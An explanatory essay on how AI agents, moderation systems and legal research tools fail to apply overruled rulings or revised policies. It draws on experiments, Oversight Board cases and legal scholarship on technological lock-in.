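A prompt or a library works only if somebody has decided whose rulings go into it. Sarkar and colleagues asked in 2024 whether an agent could work this out for itself. They put an agent based on GPT-4 into a simulated farming village with five possible crops. In each round, one or more chieftains announced which crop everyone should harvest. The other villagers followed fixed scripts and criticised anyone who harvested the wrong crop. The agent was told only that it should be a good citizen.

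Some newcomers had an added component called the normative module. Before a newcomer acted, the module predicted whether the villagers would criticise the planned harvest and whether each chieftain would disapprove of it. It then learned a weight for each chieftain with the weighted majority algorithm, which lowers the weight of any source whose predictions are wrong, so a chieftain whose announcements matched the villagers' criticism kept a high weight.

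When the village followed one of several chieftains, agents with the module chose the right crop at least 90% of the time in every setting, while agents without it often failed to settle on that crop. In another test, the village ignored its only chieftain. Agents with the module learned to do the same once there were five other villagers, but those without it often kept obeying the chieftain. Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting only three times.

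The experiment didn't test a reversal, but its design suggests how the agent would handle one. If the chieftain the village follows switched from apples to plums, the agent should switch at once, because it has learned to trust the chieftain rather than to pick apples. The purchasing agent would follow the board's September decision for the same reason.

The agent would adapt more slowly if authority moved to another body. Suppose each wrong prediction halves a body's weight, and the retailers have followed the board ten times when a rival panel disagreed. The panel's weight is then 1/1,024 of the board's. If the retailers start following the panel, the agent has to be wrong ten times before the two weights are equal. A minimum weight of 1/16 would reduce this to four.

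It would be worse if the institution changed its ruling and the community took no notice. The module learns from criticism, so if other purchasing agents went on accepting discounts and objected when one stopped to ask, the agent would conclude that the board had lost its authority. That conclusion was right in the village that ignored its chieftain, but it could be wrong soon after an overruling, because people may not have heard about it yet.

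### Changed facts that models fail to use

Even when the current information is in the prompt, a model may answer with older information. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models repeated updates to one item, such as a user's preferred way of learning, and asked for the latest value. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was nearly perfect on long prompts without updates but got worse as old values accumulated. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were earlier values of the same item. Larger models handled more updates. With 256 old values in the prompt, GPT-4o still gave an old one 32 times out of 36, while GPT-5 and Gemini made no mistakes.

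Newer models also made many errors when the history was more complicated. In one test, the model read a log of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between warehouse slots, and had to say what was in a slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus's failures occurred because it reached its output limit. When Guo and colleagues replaced the log with a summary of the final state, both models answered all 40 correctly.

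This is a good reason to let software work out the effect of a chain of rulings, like the one by the board, the panel and the council, and give the agent one line with the current rule. In a smaller test, some operations took effect only when a later line confirmed them, as a ruling might while awaiting an appeal. Opus answered 12 of 17 questions correctly, compared with 16 of 17 when each effect was recorded in the log where it happened.

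Guo and colleagues also looked inside smaller models to see whether they had lost the current value. Qwen had retained it. A simple classifier that read Qwen's internal state gave the current value an average probability of 84.8%, even when Qwen was answering with an old one.

Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. In a simplified model, each value gets a score *s*, and the chance of selecting the current value *c* when there are *k* old ones is

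P(current) = e^(*s_c*/*T*) / [e^(*s_c*/*T*) + e^(*s*₁/*T*) + … + e^(*s_k*/*T*)],

where *T* controls how strongly differences in score matter. If all the scores are equal, the current value has a 50% chance against one old value but only a 10% chance against nine. Each extra copy of an old ruling in the prompt could therefore draw some attention away from the new one, even if the new one is just as easy to find.

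Labelling the old value as out of date didn't fully solve the problem. In one test, Guo and colleagues moved a clearly historical mention of an old value closer to the question. Qwen then answered with the old value 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%, while GPT-4o never did. For smaller models, it would be wise to leave the March ruling out of the prompt unless the question is about the past.

A small Qwen model's accuracy rose from 16% to 99% when the current value was restated just before the question, but Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 42% to 65%. Guo and colleagues raised Llama's accuracy to 89% by directly shifting its attention from the old values to the current one. This method requires access to the model's internals and a program that already has the right answer, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for everyday use.

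An agent that works for months can't keep everything in its prompt, so it has to take notes. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested how well a model updates its notes when facts change, such as where a friend lives. The model read one conversation at a time, rewrote its notes within a 300-character limit, and answered questions from the notes alone.

| Model | With full conversations | With notes only |
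|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

Better models got more answers right but still lost accuracy when they had to rely on notes. When Patel increased the number of conversations per question from about two to 48, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28%. Accuracy was still 28% with 24 times as much space for notes, although this comparison used only 25 questions.

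Patel trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, by rewarding it for giving the current value in artificial conversations. Its score on real conversations rose from 9.0% to 16.7% (from 7 to 13 correct answers out of 78), still far below the score of GPT-5.4, which had no such training. This suggests that models can learn to keep notes current, but it comes from a single training run and doesn't show that training closes the gap.

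Many of the errors in Patel's test came from losing the fact altogether. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 answered that it had no information about her. A purchasing agent that lost the September ruling in this way would probably fall back on its training and accept the discount. Its notes should therefore point to the current ruling instead of summarising it.

### Changed rules

A new address or preference replaces the old one, but a new norm, such as a ruling, may apply only to some cases or only from a certain date. Guo and colleagues came closest to testing norms with 24 purchasing and scheduling problems in which the constraints changed along the way and only one action was best under the final constraints. Four reasoning models each chose that action in 88 to 95 of 96 attempts, and the remaining attempts failed because of invalid, missing or cut-off output. Strong models can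 evidently apply a revised constraint when the history is short and clear.

But those models had never trained on the old constraint, whereas the purchasing agent has been trained to accept discounts. The CaseLaw experiment could have shown whether a revised policy in the prompt overrides such training, since Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the old labels with policy information in its prompts. But they don't say whether the prompts contained the revised policy when they tested that model on the revised labels.

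*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studied rules directly, though the rules were poorly worded rather than overturned. In one example, an airline's written policy offers compensation for a delay if the customer complains and wants to change or cancel the flight. The intended rule was to compensate eligible customers whether or not they wanted to change anything, so an agent that follows the text will wrongly refuse some of them.

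PolicyBank keeps a note for each type of action the agent can take, listing when the action applies, what to check and who is eligible. After each task, a second model reads the transcript and a tester's feedback, then adds a note, revises one or makes no change. Choi and colleagues tested the agent on new variations of the same problem, with 21 airline tasks and 9 retail tasks. The table gives Gemini 3 Pro's success rates on the airline tasks.

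| What the agent had | Average success | Success in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy only | 1% | 0% |
| PolicyBank with pass-or-fail feedback | 31% | 0% |
| PolicyBank with explanations | 74% | 48% |
| Correct rule written by a person | 90% | 87% |

Explanations made the biggest difference, which fits the earlier point that a bare verdict doesn't show why a ruling changed. Even with explanations, the agent succeeded in all four attempts on only about half the tasks. It was more accurate and much more consistent when it was given the correct rule. A board that states its new rule clearly can therefore spare the agent most of this learning.

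The notes sometimes overcorrected before they settled. The airline's insurance covered cancellations for health or weather reasons, but the intended rule also covered other unforeseen events. After its first correction, the agent broadened the rule so much that it accepted a voluntary cancellation that didn't qualify. A later correction led it to separate unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. An agent learning the limits of the September ruling in the same way might ask about every discount, or about none above a certain size, until someone corrected it.

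The experiment took its "intended" rules from an existing benchmark whose answer key sometimes contradicted its written policy. Auditors had treated these contradictions as mistakes in the key, but Choi and colleagues treated the key as the true rule. PolicyBank therefore learned to follow feedback over the written policy, which helps with overrulings only if the feedback is right.

If a tester who hasn't heard about the September reversal sees the agent stop to ask about a discount and comments that it should have accepted, PolicyBank could write the March rule back into its notes. It would be safer to let feedback fill gaps in a rule but require a board decision before a note can contradict the rule. When the board issues a new ruling, staff should also review every note based on the old text, because the agent will otherwise keep consulting those notes.

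## What deployed systems have done when rulings or policies changed

Companies that run large platforms revise their policies while their systems keep making decisions, so they can't wait for a perfect updating method. Some have published their procedures, and an outside board has investigated several failures. Most of the evidence concerns content moderation, and a little comes from legal research tools and developers of general-purpose models.

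### Routine policy changes

Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, describe how moderation worked at the time, drawing on their experience at Facebook. Classifiers immediately removed posts they flagged with high confidence as breaking a rule, and sent doubtful posts to human reviewers. The policies kept changing. When people began posting bogus COVID-19 treatments, for example, Facebook updated its guidance to clarify that an existing policy on imminent physical harm covered such posts.

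Reviewers can follow new guidance the day they read it, but a classifier trained on past decisions has to be retrained. The platform has to either wait until reviewers have made enough new decisions to train on, which is slow, retrain on the few it has and accept more errors, or pay people to relabel old posts.

The wait for new labels depends on how common the violation is. Halevy and colleagues note that hate speech and nudity are relatively frequent, while child abuse and trafficking are relatively rare. If a classifier needs 2,000 new labels, a category with 400 cases a day supplies them in five days, but one with two cases a day takes nearly three years.

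Language models have made the second step faster, since a team can rewrite a prompt in seconds, but the team still has to find out what a policy change did. Pinterest's experts therefore finish relabelling their reference set before anyone changes a prompt or retrains a reviewer. A flow chart in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* shows how many items moved from each old label to each new one. The policy team can use it to check its wording. If the retailers' association had meant to restrict only early-payment discounts, and the chart showed 40 bulk discounts moving to "violation", the new rule would be too broad.

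Pinterest then retests the people and models that apply the policy, including single human reviewers, majority votes of three reviewers, and each combination of language model and prompt. It measures their agreement with each other separately from their agreement with the experts. This is useful after a reversal because if none of the reviewers know about the change, they will still agree with each other but get the affected cases wrong.

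The published scores, which cover adult content, show why a rewritten prompt needs its own test. With one prompt, GPT-5 found 10.3 percentage points less of the violating content than a single human reviewer. With another, it found 13.5 points more, but it also wrongly flagged 16.5 points more of the acceptable content. The model was the same both times, so a quick edit to the prompt can change far more than the rule the editor meant to change.

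Testing against the new labels alone can miss that an agent has become worse at the rules that didn't change, because its overall score doesn't always fall, contrary to the argument in Pinterest's paper. Suppose the reference set has 1,000 items, the revision changes 100 labels, and a model with the old prompt used to get 90% of the items right.

| | 900 unchanged labels | 100 changed labels | All 1,000 |
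|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 810 right (90%) | 10 right (10%) | 820 right (82%) |
| New prompt | 765 right (85%) | 90 right (90%) | 855 right (85.5%) |

The new prompt scores 3.5 points higher on the new labels, even though it made the model worse at every rule that stayed the same. The team could easily blame a harder policy for the drop from the earlier 90% to 85.5%. Pinterest already has both sets of labels, so it could report results for changed and unchanged rules separately without more labeling.

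Another of Pinterest's checks helps trace why scores change. The team periodically runs the same model with the same prompt on the same version of the reference set. If the score moves, the cause can't be the policy or the content, so the engineers look for a software fault. The procedure is sensible, but the paper doesn't give scores from before and after an actual policy change, so it doesn't show how far reviewers and models fall behind after one.

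### One mistaken entry in an image bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed the comment sixteen months later. It had been viewed three times, and nobody had reported it.

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains how Meta came to remove a cartoon posted in a comment 16 months earlier. The Board reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, and its verdict on a post binds the company. Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have found to break a rule, and software finds matches by digital fingerprint, or hash. For some banks the software checks only new uploads, but for others it also scans old posts, which is how a comment that old could be removed. A reviewer had mistakenly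 put the cartoon into a bank for criminal organisations, even though entries to that kind of bank need two reviewers to agree.

The user appealed, but Meta upheld the removal, this time under its policy on violence and incitement. Meta later acknowledged that both decisions were wrong. Other people appealed against the removal of the same cartoon, and 210 of the 215 appeals succeeded. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank, so the system kept removing other copies.

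Meta had an alarm for this situation, and the removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to an engineering team at about the time Meta removed the user's comment. Nobody had reviewed the entry when the Board took up the case a month later. The Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had passed the alert on to the people responsible for deciding if the cartoon broke a rule. Meta then restored the remaining copies and cancelled the penalties on their owners' accounts.

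This was a correction rather than an overruling, in the terms used for the purchasing agent, since the cartoon had never broken Meta's rules. But the bank would have treated an overruled entry the same way, because it stores a verdict without the reasons and applies it to every match until somebody deletes it. Deleting the entry was technically trivial, but it stayed in the bank because the people who could delete it never learned of 210 correct decisions on appeal.

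### What became of the repairs

The Board recommended that Meta reassess banked images whose removal is overturned in many appeals, limit how long a re-review may take, and publish the rate of mistaken entries for each policy.

Meta rejected the third recommendation in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2022), saying that figures for individual banks would confuse people without more context. It accepted the other two in part. Some teams already used what Meta called an appeals circuit breaker, and Meta expected more to adopt one. This feature pauses a banked image after a small number of successful appeals, if they make up a reasonable share of the total, so that staff can review it again.

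A small number of successful appeals is enough. If reviewers wrongly grant 10% of the appeals against an entry that belongs in the bank, and decide each appeal independently, the chance of five successes in a row is 1 in 100,000. With a breaker set at five, the cartoon would probably have been removed from the bank about 200 successful appeals earlier.

Progress after that was slow. In May, Meta (2023) reported that staff in some policy areas were still going through successful appeals by hand to find wrongly banked images, a process it hoped to automate by the end of the year. Some areas had begun to require three reviewers to agree on a new entry. In November, Meta (2023) declared the first recommendation complete, mainly because a working group was standardising the banks. The Board had asked for the appeal rates that trigger a review and for public confirmation that every bank meant to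 catch violations had such a mechanism. The November update contains no rates and commits Meta to reassessment only "where applicable". The Oversight Board's *H2 2023 Transparency Report* (2024) still credited Meta with refining this part of its system.

Meta took longer to set the time limit. In its report on the second half of 2024, it described a new tool that detects when a banked image suddenly matches a large volume of posts. The tool then stops acting on the image until staff have reviewed it, which they should do within 36 hours. A year later, about three years after the decision, Meta marked the recommendation complete and added that if the review is late, the system permanently stops enforcing that entry. Meta gave the detailed guidance to the Board in confidence.

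The last change is the most important because a flagged entry now lapses if staff don't review it in time, whereas in 2022 an unreviewed entry stayed in force. A late review could let a terrorist video circulate, but the change gives the company a strong reason to review on time.

The tool would help much less after a policy change, because it responds to spikes in matches and a revised policy doesn't make an old entry match more posts. An image that turns up twice a month would never set it off. Successful appeals are a better signal, provided the people deciding them know the new policy. The surest method is to reread the relevant entries on the day the policy changes. Meta's banks make that fairly practical because each bank belongs to one policy or section of a policy, so the staff know where to look.

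### Identical posts in parallel context

An Oversight Board decision automatically applies only to the post under review. The Board's charter also requires Meta to assess whether it can feasibly apply the decision to identical content with parallel context. The Board can recommend policy changes too, and Meta must respond to these recommendations but does not have to adopt them.

Meta only has to consider applying the decision, and can conclude that doing so isn't feasible. The duty is also limited to "identical" content in a "parallel context", which excludes redrawn versions of the cartoon, different cartoons that make the same point, and copies that people used for another purpose. For example, if someone posted the cartoon with a caption urging readers to attack police officers, the image would be identical, but the Board's reasons wouldn't protect the post.

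Software can find every copy of the image in moments by matching hashes, but it is poor at deciding whether the context is parallel, which requires a person or model to read the caption and the surrounding conversation. In the cartoon case, Meta could restore every copy because the image itself broke no rule and the bank had removed the copies without regard to context.

For past posts, the duty provides some of the fairness between litigants that decided *Griffith*, since people who posted the same image don't all have to win their own case. It would suit the retailers' association too. If a supplier had sent 400 retailers the same offer of 2% off, the September decision would plainly apply to every offer that reached an agent with no instructions about payment dates. If a retailer had told its agent in writing to take any discount it could get, the offer would be the same but the context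 would be different. A maintainer could use a script to relabel the first group and send the second to an expert.

### An exception lost for three years

The cartoon was one wrong entry in a system that otherwise had the right rules. In another case, Facebook's reviewers worked from an incomplete rulebook.

In early 2021 an Instagram user encouraged people to discuss the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) who is imprisoned in Turkey. Facebook, as the company was then called, classified the PKK as a dangerous organisation and prohibited support for it. A moderator removed the post on February 12 as a call to support Öcalan and the PKK. Facebook told the user it couldn't review the appeal because the pandemic had reduced its capacity. A second moderator reviewed it anyway and agreed with the first.

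After the user appealed to the Board, Facebook found that a piece of internal guidance had been "inadvertently not transferred" to a new review system in 2018 (Oversight Board, 2021). Facebook had written the guidance in 2017, partly because of concern about Öcalan's imprisonment, to let users discuss the conditions in which a designated person is confined. For three years, moderators enforced the prohibition without this exception.

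The appeal failed here because the second moderator had the same incomplete guidance as the first and repeated the mistake. A count of successful appeals would therefore have shown nothing unusual, unlike in the cartoon case, where reviewers on appeal nearly always reached the right answer but their decisions did not change the bank. Users couldn't point out the exception because Facebook had never published it. The Oversight Board said the loss went unnoticed because of this secrecy and the habit of removing anything that looked like support.

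The Board also held that the post should have stayed up even without the exception, because the user had not advocated violence or expressed support for the PKK. It told Facebook to restore the guidance immediately, and the company did so within weeks, according to Engadget's *Facebook restores policy it 'lost' three years ago*.

The Board also recommended that Facebook evaluate its automated enforcement of the policy and, where necessary, update its classifiers' training data by removing mistakes made without the guidance and adding examples that reflected the restored exception. This is one of the few times a body that reviews rulings has also asked for corrections to the models trained on them. Without such corrections, a classifier trained on three years of removals would have kept treating posts about prison conditions as support for terrorism, even after the missing paragraph was restored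 to the manual.

In this case the labels from 2017 were right and the newer ones were wrong, the opposite of what most remedies for old labels assume. A method that gives recent labels more weight would have strengthened the error. A search for policy changes would have missed it, because Facebook had never decided to change the policy. Two precautions that take little effort might have caught it. One is to compare the text of the rules before and after any move between systems. The other is to keep a test case for every exception, including the rarely used ones, and to run them all after each migration.

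It is hard to say how common such losses are. The Oversight Board was concerned that the missing guidance had led to many other wrongful removals, but it had no count. In the cartoon case it learned how many copies Meta had removed, but Meta barred it from publishing the number. Both failures came to light because a user persisted and the Board happened to choose the case. The Board overturned Meta in 82% of its decisions in the second half of 2023, but it picks difficult and doubtful cases, so that figure is weak evidence about the millions of decisions that nobody appealed. Developers can learn from case reports like these that a failure is possible and often how it happens, but not how frequently to expect it.

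### YouTube's readmission of banned creators

YouTube faced the more common problem of a policy it had deliberately dropped. During the pandemic and after the 2020 US election, it terminated channels over claims about COVID-19 and the election result. It later relaxed those rules and had retired the last of its separate COVID-19 policies by December 2024, but the terminated channels stayed closed.

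In September 2025, YouTube's parent company told the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee that creators would be able to return if YouTube had terminated them under policies "no longer in effect", Deseret News reported. The newspaper described this as restoring thousands of accounts. The programme that opened on October 9 offered less than restoration. Bloomberg Law's *YouTubers Banned Over Covid, Election Misinfo May Soon Return* (2025) describes it as a chance for users with lifetime terminations to rejoin, with a particular focus on those banned under retired rules.

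Under the terms YouTube announced, creators could apply for a new channel starting one year after their old one was terminated. YouTube would consider factors such as how severe or persistent the violations had been, and it excluded people it had banned for copyright infringement. Successful applicants started without their old subscribers or videos, but could re-upload any old videos that complied with the current rules.

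A successful appeal establishes that the termination was a mistake under the rules of the time, and the creator gets the original channel back, whereas readmission leaves the termination in place. In legal terms, YouTube changed its rules prospectively and then offered clemency to some of the people it had punished under the old ones.

In a training dataset, a successful appeal corrects the original label. Retiring a policy works like an overruling, so a video that broke the COVID-19 policy in 2021 keeps its "violation" label with the original date and gets a second label, "permitted", that applies today.

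The second label should depend on which policy was retired, not on whether the creator was readmitted. The programme was also open to people whose conduct would still break the rules, and YouTube may readmit them simply because enough time has passed. Relabelling all of every readmitted creator's old videos as "permitted" would therefore teach the model that some current violations are acceptable.

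Re-uploading is also a good test of whether the systems match the current policy. If a classifier still reflects the 2021 removals, it will flag the same videos again, and the returning creators will discover this before the platform does. A platform could run a sample of those videos through its classifiers before inviting anyone back.

### Overruled law in legal research tools

Legal AI tools have made frequent errors even when their makers have long sold citators, services that warn lawyers when a later court has overruled a case. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) put about 200 legal questions to three AI products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which own the two best-known citators. Depending on the product, between 17% and 33% of the answers contained false statements or cited sources that didn't support them.

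When the researchers asked how courts should review abortion regulations under the US Constitution, the LexisNexis tool described the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in *Dobbs* in 2022. The tool retrieves documents before it answers, so it didn't depend on what its model had learned in training. But judges had applied *Casey* for three decades, and a search for the standard of review will find many opinions that treat it as good law.

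The overall error rates cover every kind of falsehood, and only some of those errors involve overruled authority. The tests also date from 2024, and the companies have changed their products since. They still show that a system can have a record of overrulings and fail to use it in an answer. LexisNexis already had a record that *Casey* was no longer good law, but its product did not use it. A register of overturned rulings would likewise be of little use to the purchasing agent unless the software checked every retrieved ruling against the register before the model saw the text.

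Lawyers who rely on such answers may have trouble catching this kind of error. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The problem came to light because opposing counsel couldn't find the cases. But an overruled decision is real and its quotations are accurate, so a lawyer who confirms only that the case exists could still cite it.

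### When AI developers revise their own standards

Developers of general-purpose models act as both the board and the company that trains the agent, because they write the standard and also have to train the model to follow it. OpenAI calls its standard the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company reorganised it around five values and removed much of the detailed style guidance. Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model, Claude, and it published a new version in January 2026.

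*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar et al., 2024) describes one of OpenAI's training methods. The developers first give a model the relevant safety policy with each prompt, and the model reasons about what the policy requires as it answers. They then remove the policy text from these examples and train the model on the rest, so that it learns to recall the policy without seeing it. In a second stage of training, a judge model that can read the policy scores the answers.

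When the policy is revised, the judge needs only the new text. The trained model has memorised the old policy and may keep reasoning from it, so the developers have to generate new examples and train it again. *Deliberative Alignment* doesn't test how well a second round of training displaces a policy learned in the first, which is the result that would most help somebody in the purchasing agent's position.

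Anthropic's constitution says that the company trains Claude to understand the document and uses it to generate and grade training data. It also says that the text will probably change in important ways. Revising it therefore affects future training but not the models already in use. If examples and grades produced under an earlier version are reused, they could train the next model on a superseded passage, much as the reward model from May still reflects the March ruling.

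Both companies publish far more about what their models should do than about how they update trained models after a revision. An outsider can compare two versions of the text to see which sentences changed. To learn whether a model's behavior changed accordingly, someone would have to do what Pinterest does with its reference set and write a few hundred situations in which the two versions require different conduct, add others in which they agree, and run the old and new models on all of them.

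## Whether AI could keep superseded standards in force

If nobody updates the purchasing agents after September, the March rule could stay in force in practice. This risk is called lock-in. Legal scholars have given theoretical reasons to expect lock-in, but the experimental evidence is newer and much less direct.

### The legal argument

Crootof (2019) gave this risk its name in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*. Crootof argues that judge-made law normally changes as judges learn from new experiences, retire and are replaced, and as many small reinterpretations add up to new law. Software doesn't change in these ways by itself. Once a court or agency translates a rule into a program, the program applies that version until somebody pays to change it, and bureaucratic habit and lobbying can make this as hard as changing a statute. People also notice a program less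 than a statute, so fewer of them object.

Translating a rule into code also fixes one reading of it. Crootof cites an experiment in which groups of programmers automated the enforcement of a speed limit. For the same driving, programs that followed the letter of the law issued an average of about 498 tickets, while programs that followed its intent issued an average of 1.5.

A human judge could still override the program, but Crootof doubts this will be enough. The systems' designers want people to step in only for unusual cases, but when social norms shift, the program produces unfair results in ordinary cases. Judges may also trust the program too much, lose practice in deciding cases themselves, or face more criticism for departing from its advice than for following it.

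*Code-Driven Law* (Hildebrandt, 2020) focuses more narrowly on legal norms written as computer code, such as an insurance contract that automatically raises a driver's premium when the car detects fatigue. A programmer has to state the rule formally and settle in advance what each term covers, although nobody can foresee every future case or train a model on future data. Under written law, courts can deal with unforeseen cases because a word like "reasonable" leaves room for the parties to argue and for the court to decide. Code enacts, interprets and applies the rule in one step, so it extends past decisions to new cases without that argument.

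Hildebrandt's premise about future data fits both a program that blocks payments above $50,000 and a language model. The premise about fixed terms fits the program better, because a language model can apply "reasonable" to new facts and read a revised standard in its prompt.

In the Cambridge working paper *Engineered Autopoiesis*, Markou (2026) examines how automation affects law's capacity for revision. The paper responds to a book by Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie, who predict that computers will resolve legal uncertainty on demand. Markou starts from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's premise that people treat norms differently from forecasts. They revise a forecast when it fails, but when somebody steals, they keep the rule against theft and call the act a violation. Law therefore needs separate procedures for changing its norms, such as argument and appeal, and these take time.

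Markou argues that automation weakens these procedures at several points. Designers decide which facts count and set the thresholds before any lawyer sees the case. Predicted outcomes then shape what people do, so some conflicts never become disputes. When software detects, decides and enforces in one process, nobody has time to object.

Markou also quotes the scholar Reuben Binns, who observes that in machine learning, fresh data "adds to, but does not overrule the model globally". An appeal court can overturn a precedent with one decision, but one new example barely changes a model trained on thousands. This limitation applies only when a developer appends new rulings to the training data without relabelling the old ones or keeping them in a case library.

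None of these three works measures how often an old standard survives because of automation. Agreement among legal theorists is also weaker evidence than it might seem. *Is code destined to supersede law* notes that Roger Brownsword and William Lucy, who make related arguments, build on Hildebrandt's work, and it treats all three as holding versions of a single theory.

### Four mechanisms

The legal argument combines several processes that need different remedies. In the simplest, old rulings outnumber new ones, as in the file with 900 overruled discount cases and 100 current ones. This can occur without any feedback between people and machines, and relabelling fixes it.

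A model can also keep an old standard in force when its own rulings become training data. Suppose the retailers' association lets a model decide routine complaints, and the developer trains the next version on the year's decisions. If the model decides 800 complaints by the March standard and human panels decide 200 by the September one, 80% of the new batch follows the old standard. Every ruling in that batch was made after the reversal, so filtering by date or giving older rulings less weight would not solve the problem. The developer has to record who or what made each ruling, and either leave the model's own rulings out of the training data or have a person check them.

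That precaution fails if people defer to the model, because the human rulings then carry the old standard too. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that filtering can keep machine-made content out of a dataset but can't restore the independence of the people who produce the rest. Markou gives the example of risk scores in sentencing. Even when a score doesn't bind the judge, it affects which sentences look prudent and which need extra justification. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that norms of relying on AI can reinforce themselves even when they leave the group worse off. An institution can protect itself by having people decide some cases before they see the model's answer.

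Finally, fewer disputes may reach a body that could overrule the standard. Suppose retailers bring 400 complaints a year about discounts, and 1% of them challenge the rule itself. The board then has four chances a year to reconsider the rule. If a prediction tool leads 90% of the complainants to give up, the board has one chance every two and a half years. This mechanism prevents the overruling, while the others keep a standard in use after it has been overruled. An agent that always obeys an outdated prohibition also never creates a test case. The students convicted of trespass in Columbia could challenge South Carolina's reading of its statute because they had stayed in their seats.

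Markou gives no count of missing disputes, and Hildebrandt thinks automation could instead cause a surge of lawsuits from people whose cases rigid code got wrong. The outcome probably depends on whether people can see how the software decided their case and can afford to contest it, since a retailer, for example, is unlikely to hire a lawyer over one discount.

### A model of copying and deference

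A simple model, constructed here for illustration, shows how copying and deference combine after an overruling. Rulings come in rounds. Let *p* be the share of rulings in a round that follow the old standard. In the next round, models make a share *a* of the rulings by reproducing the last round's mix of answers. People make the rest, and in a share *b* of their rulings they follow the models. In all their other rulings they apply the new standard. The old answer can therefore come from the models, which contribute *ap*, or from people who follow them, who contribute (1 − *a*)*bp*. Adding these gives

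next *p* = (*a* + (1 − *a*)*b*) · *p*.

Suppose every ruling follows the old standard at first, so *p* = 1, and models make half of all later rulings. If people never follow the models, the multiplier is 0.5, and 3% of rulings still follow the old standard after five rounds. If people follow the models in 60% of their rulings, the multiplier is 0.8, and 33% still do.

| How often people follow the models (*b*) | Old standard after five rounds, if models make 50% of rulings | If models make 90% |
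|---|---|---|
| Never (0) | 3% | 59% |
| In 60% of their rulings (0.6) | 33% | 82% |
| Always (1) | 100% | 100% |

The old standard eventually disappears unless automation or deference is total. In most cases, the model predicts a delay, which can be long. With AI making 90% of rulings and *b* = 0.6, the old standard's share takes 74 rounds to fall below 5%.

This assumes that models reproduce the last round's proportions. An agent that has to choose one action may instead take whichever answer was more common. In the earlier case, where models make half the rulings and *b* = 0.6, 80% of first-round rulings follow the old standard: all of the models' and 60% of the humans'. The old answer is still in the majority, so the models choose it again in every later round. Its share stays at 80% permanently instead of slowly falling, even though 40% of human rulings apply the new rule from the start.

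In the model, no developer relabels anything, no agent reads the new ruling, and no higher body corrects the mistakes. It also starts after the overruling, so it can't represent disputes that never reach the board. The values of *a* and *b* are invented, and an institution would have to measure its own.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, the best-known attempt to test for lock-in, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) claim that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to people with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs. They argue that the population eventually settles on a false belief that new evidence can hardly shift. They support this with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real ChatGPT use.

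In the mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs and broadcasts the result, and people combine the broadcast with their own measurements. Their mistake is to treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already contains what they told the AI earlier. Write λ₁ for the weight the AI gives each person's reported confidence and λ₂ for the weight each person gives the AI's. Qiu and colleagues prove that if

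(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the probability that people's beliefs converge on the truth is zero. At 1 or below, they converge on it with certainty.

The product is the factor by which confidence grows or shrinks each time it passes from people to the AI and back. The AI receives one unit of confidence from each of *N* − 1 people, scales each unit by λ₁ and adds them up, and each person then scales the total by λ₂. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, one unit comes back as 1.21, so confidence compounds. New measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so they soon have almost no influence, and the group stays near wherever the early errors had pushed it. With both weights at 0.09, one unit comes back as 0.81, and the measurements eventually outweigh the early errors. A larger population makes the threshold easier to cross if the weights stay the same, but Qiu and colleagues note that people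 tend to give each person's view less weight as a group grows.

The proof shows that double-counting alone can entrench a mistake, even if nobody wants to preserve it. But the proof is about a fixed quantity that people can measure only with error, whereas anyone can read an overruling. If people and models give the board's text priority over what everybody else seems to think, the loop has much less effect.

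For the simulation, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The topics included whether population decline is good for future generations. The model also played an authority that read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people then revised their views. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group converged near one end, at about 0.1 or 0.9, and this held across eight runs.

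This shows that the loop can narrow opinion among copies of one model told to trust the authority. It is weak evidence about people. One model played every part, so its own leanings may explain some of the convergence. The agents also received no new evidence along the way. Qiu and colleagues list adding it as a next step, and for overrulings that step is the most important one, because a new ruling is new evidence that arrives partway through.

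The third part uses WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT's models through a free site over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree, and measured diversity by how far apart two random concepts lie in it. Their main measure covers concepts related to morality, politics or religion. They expected diversity to fall over time, and to start falling faster whenever a new version of a model replaced the old one.

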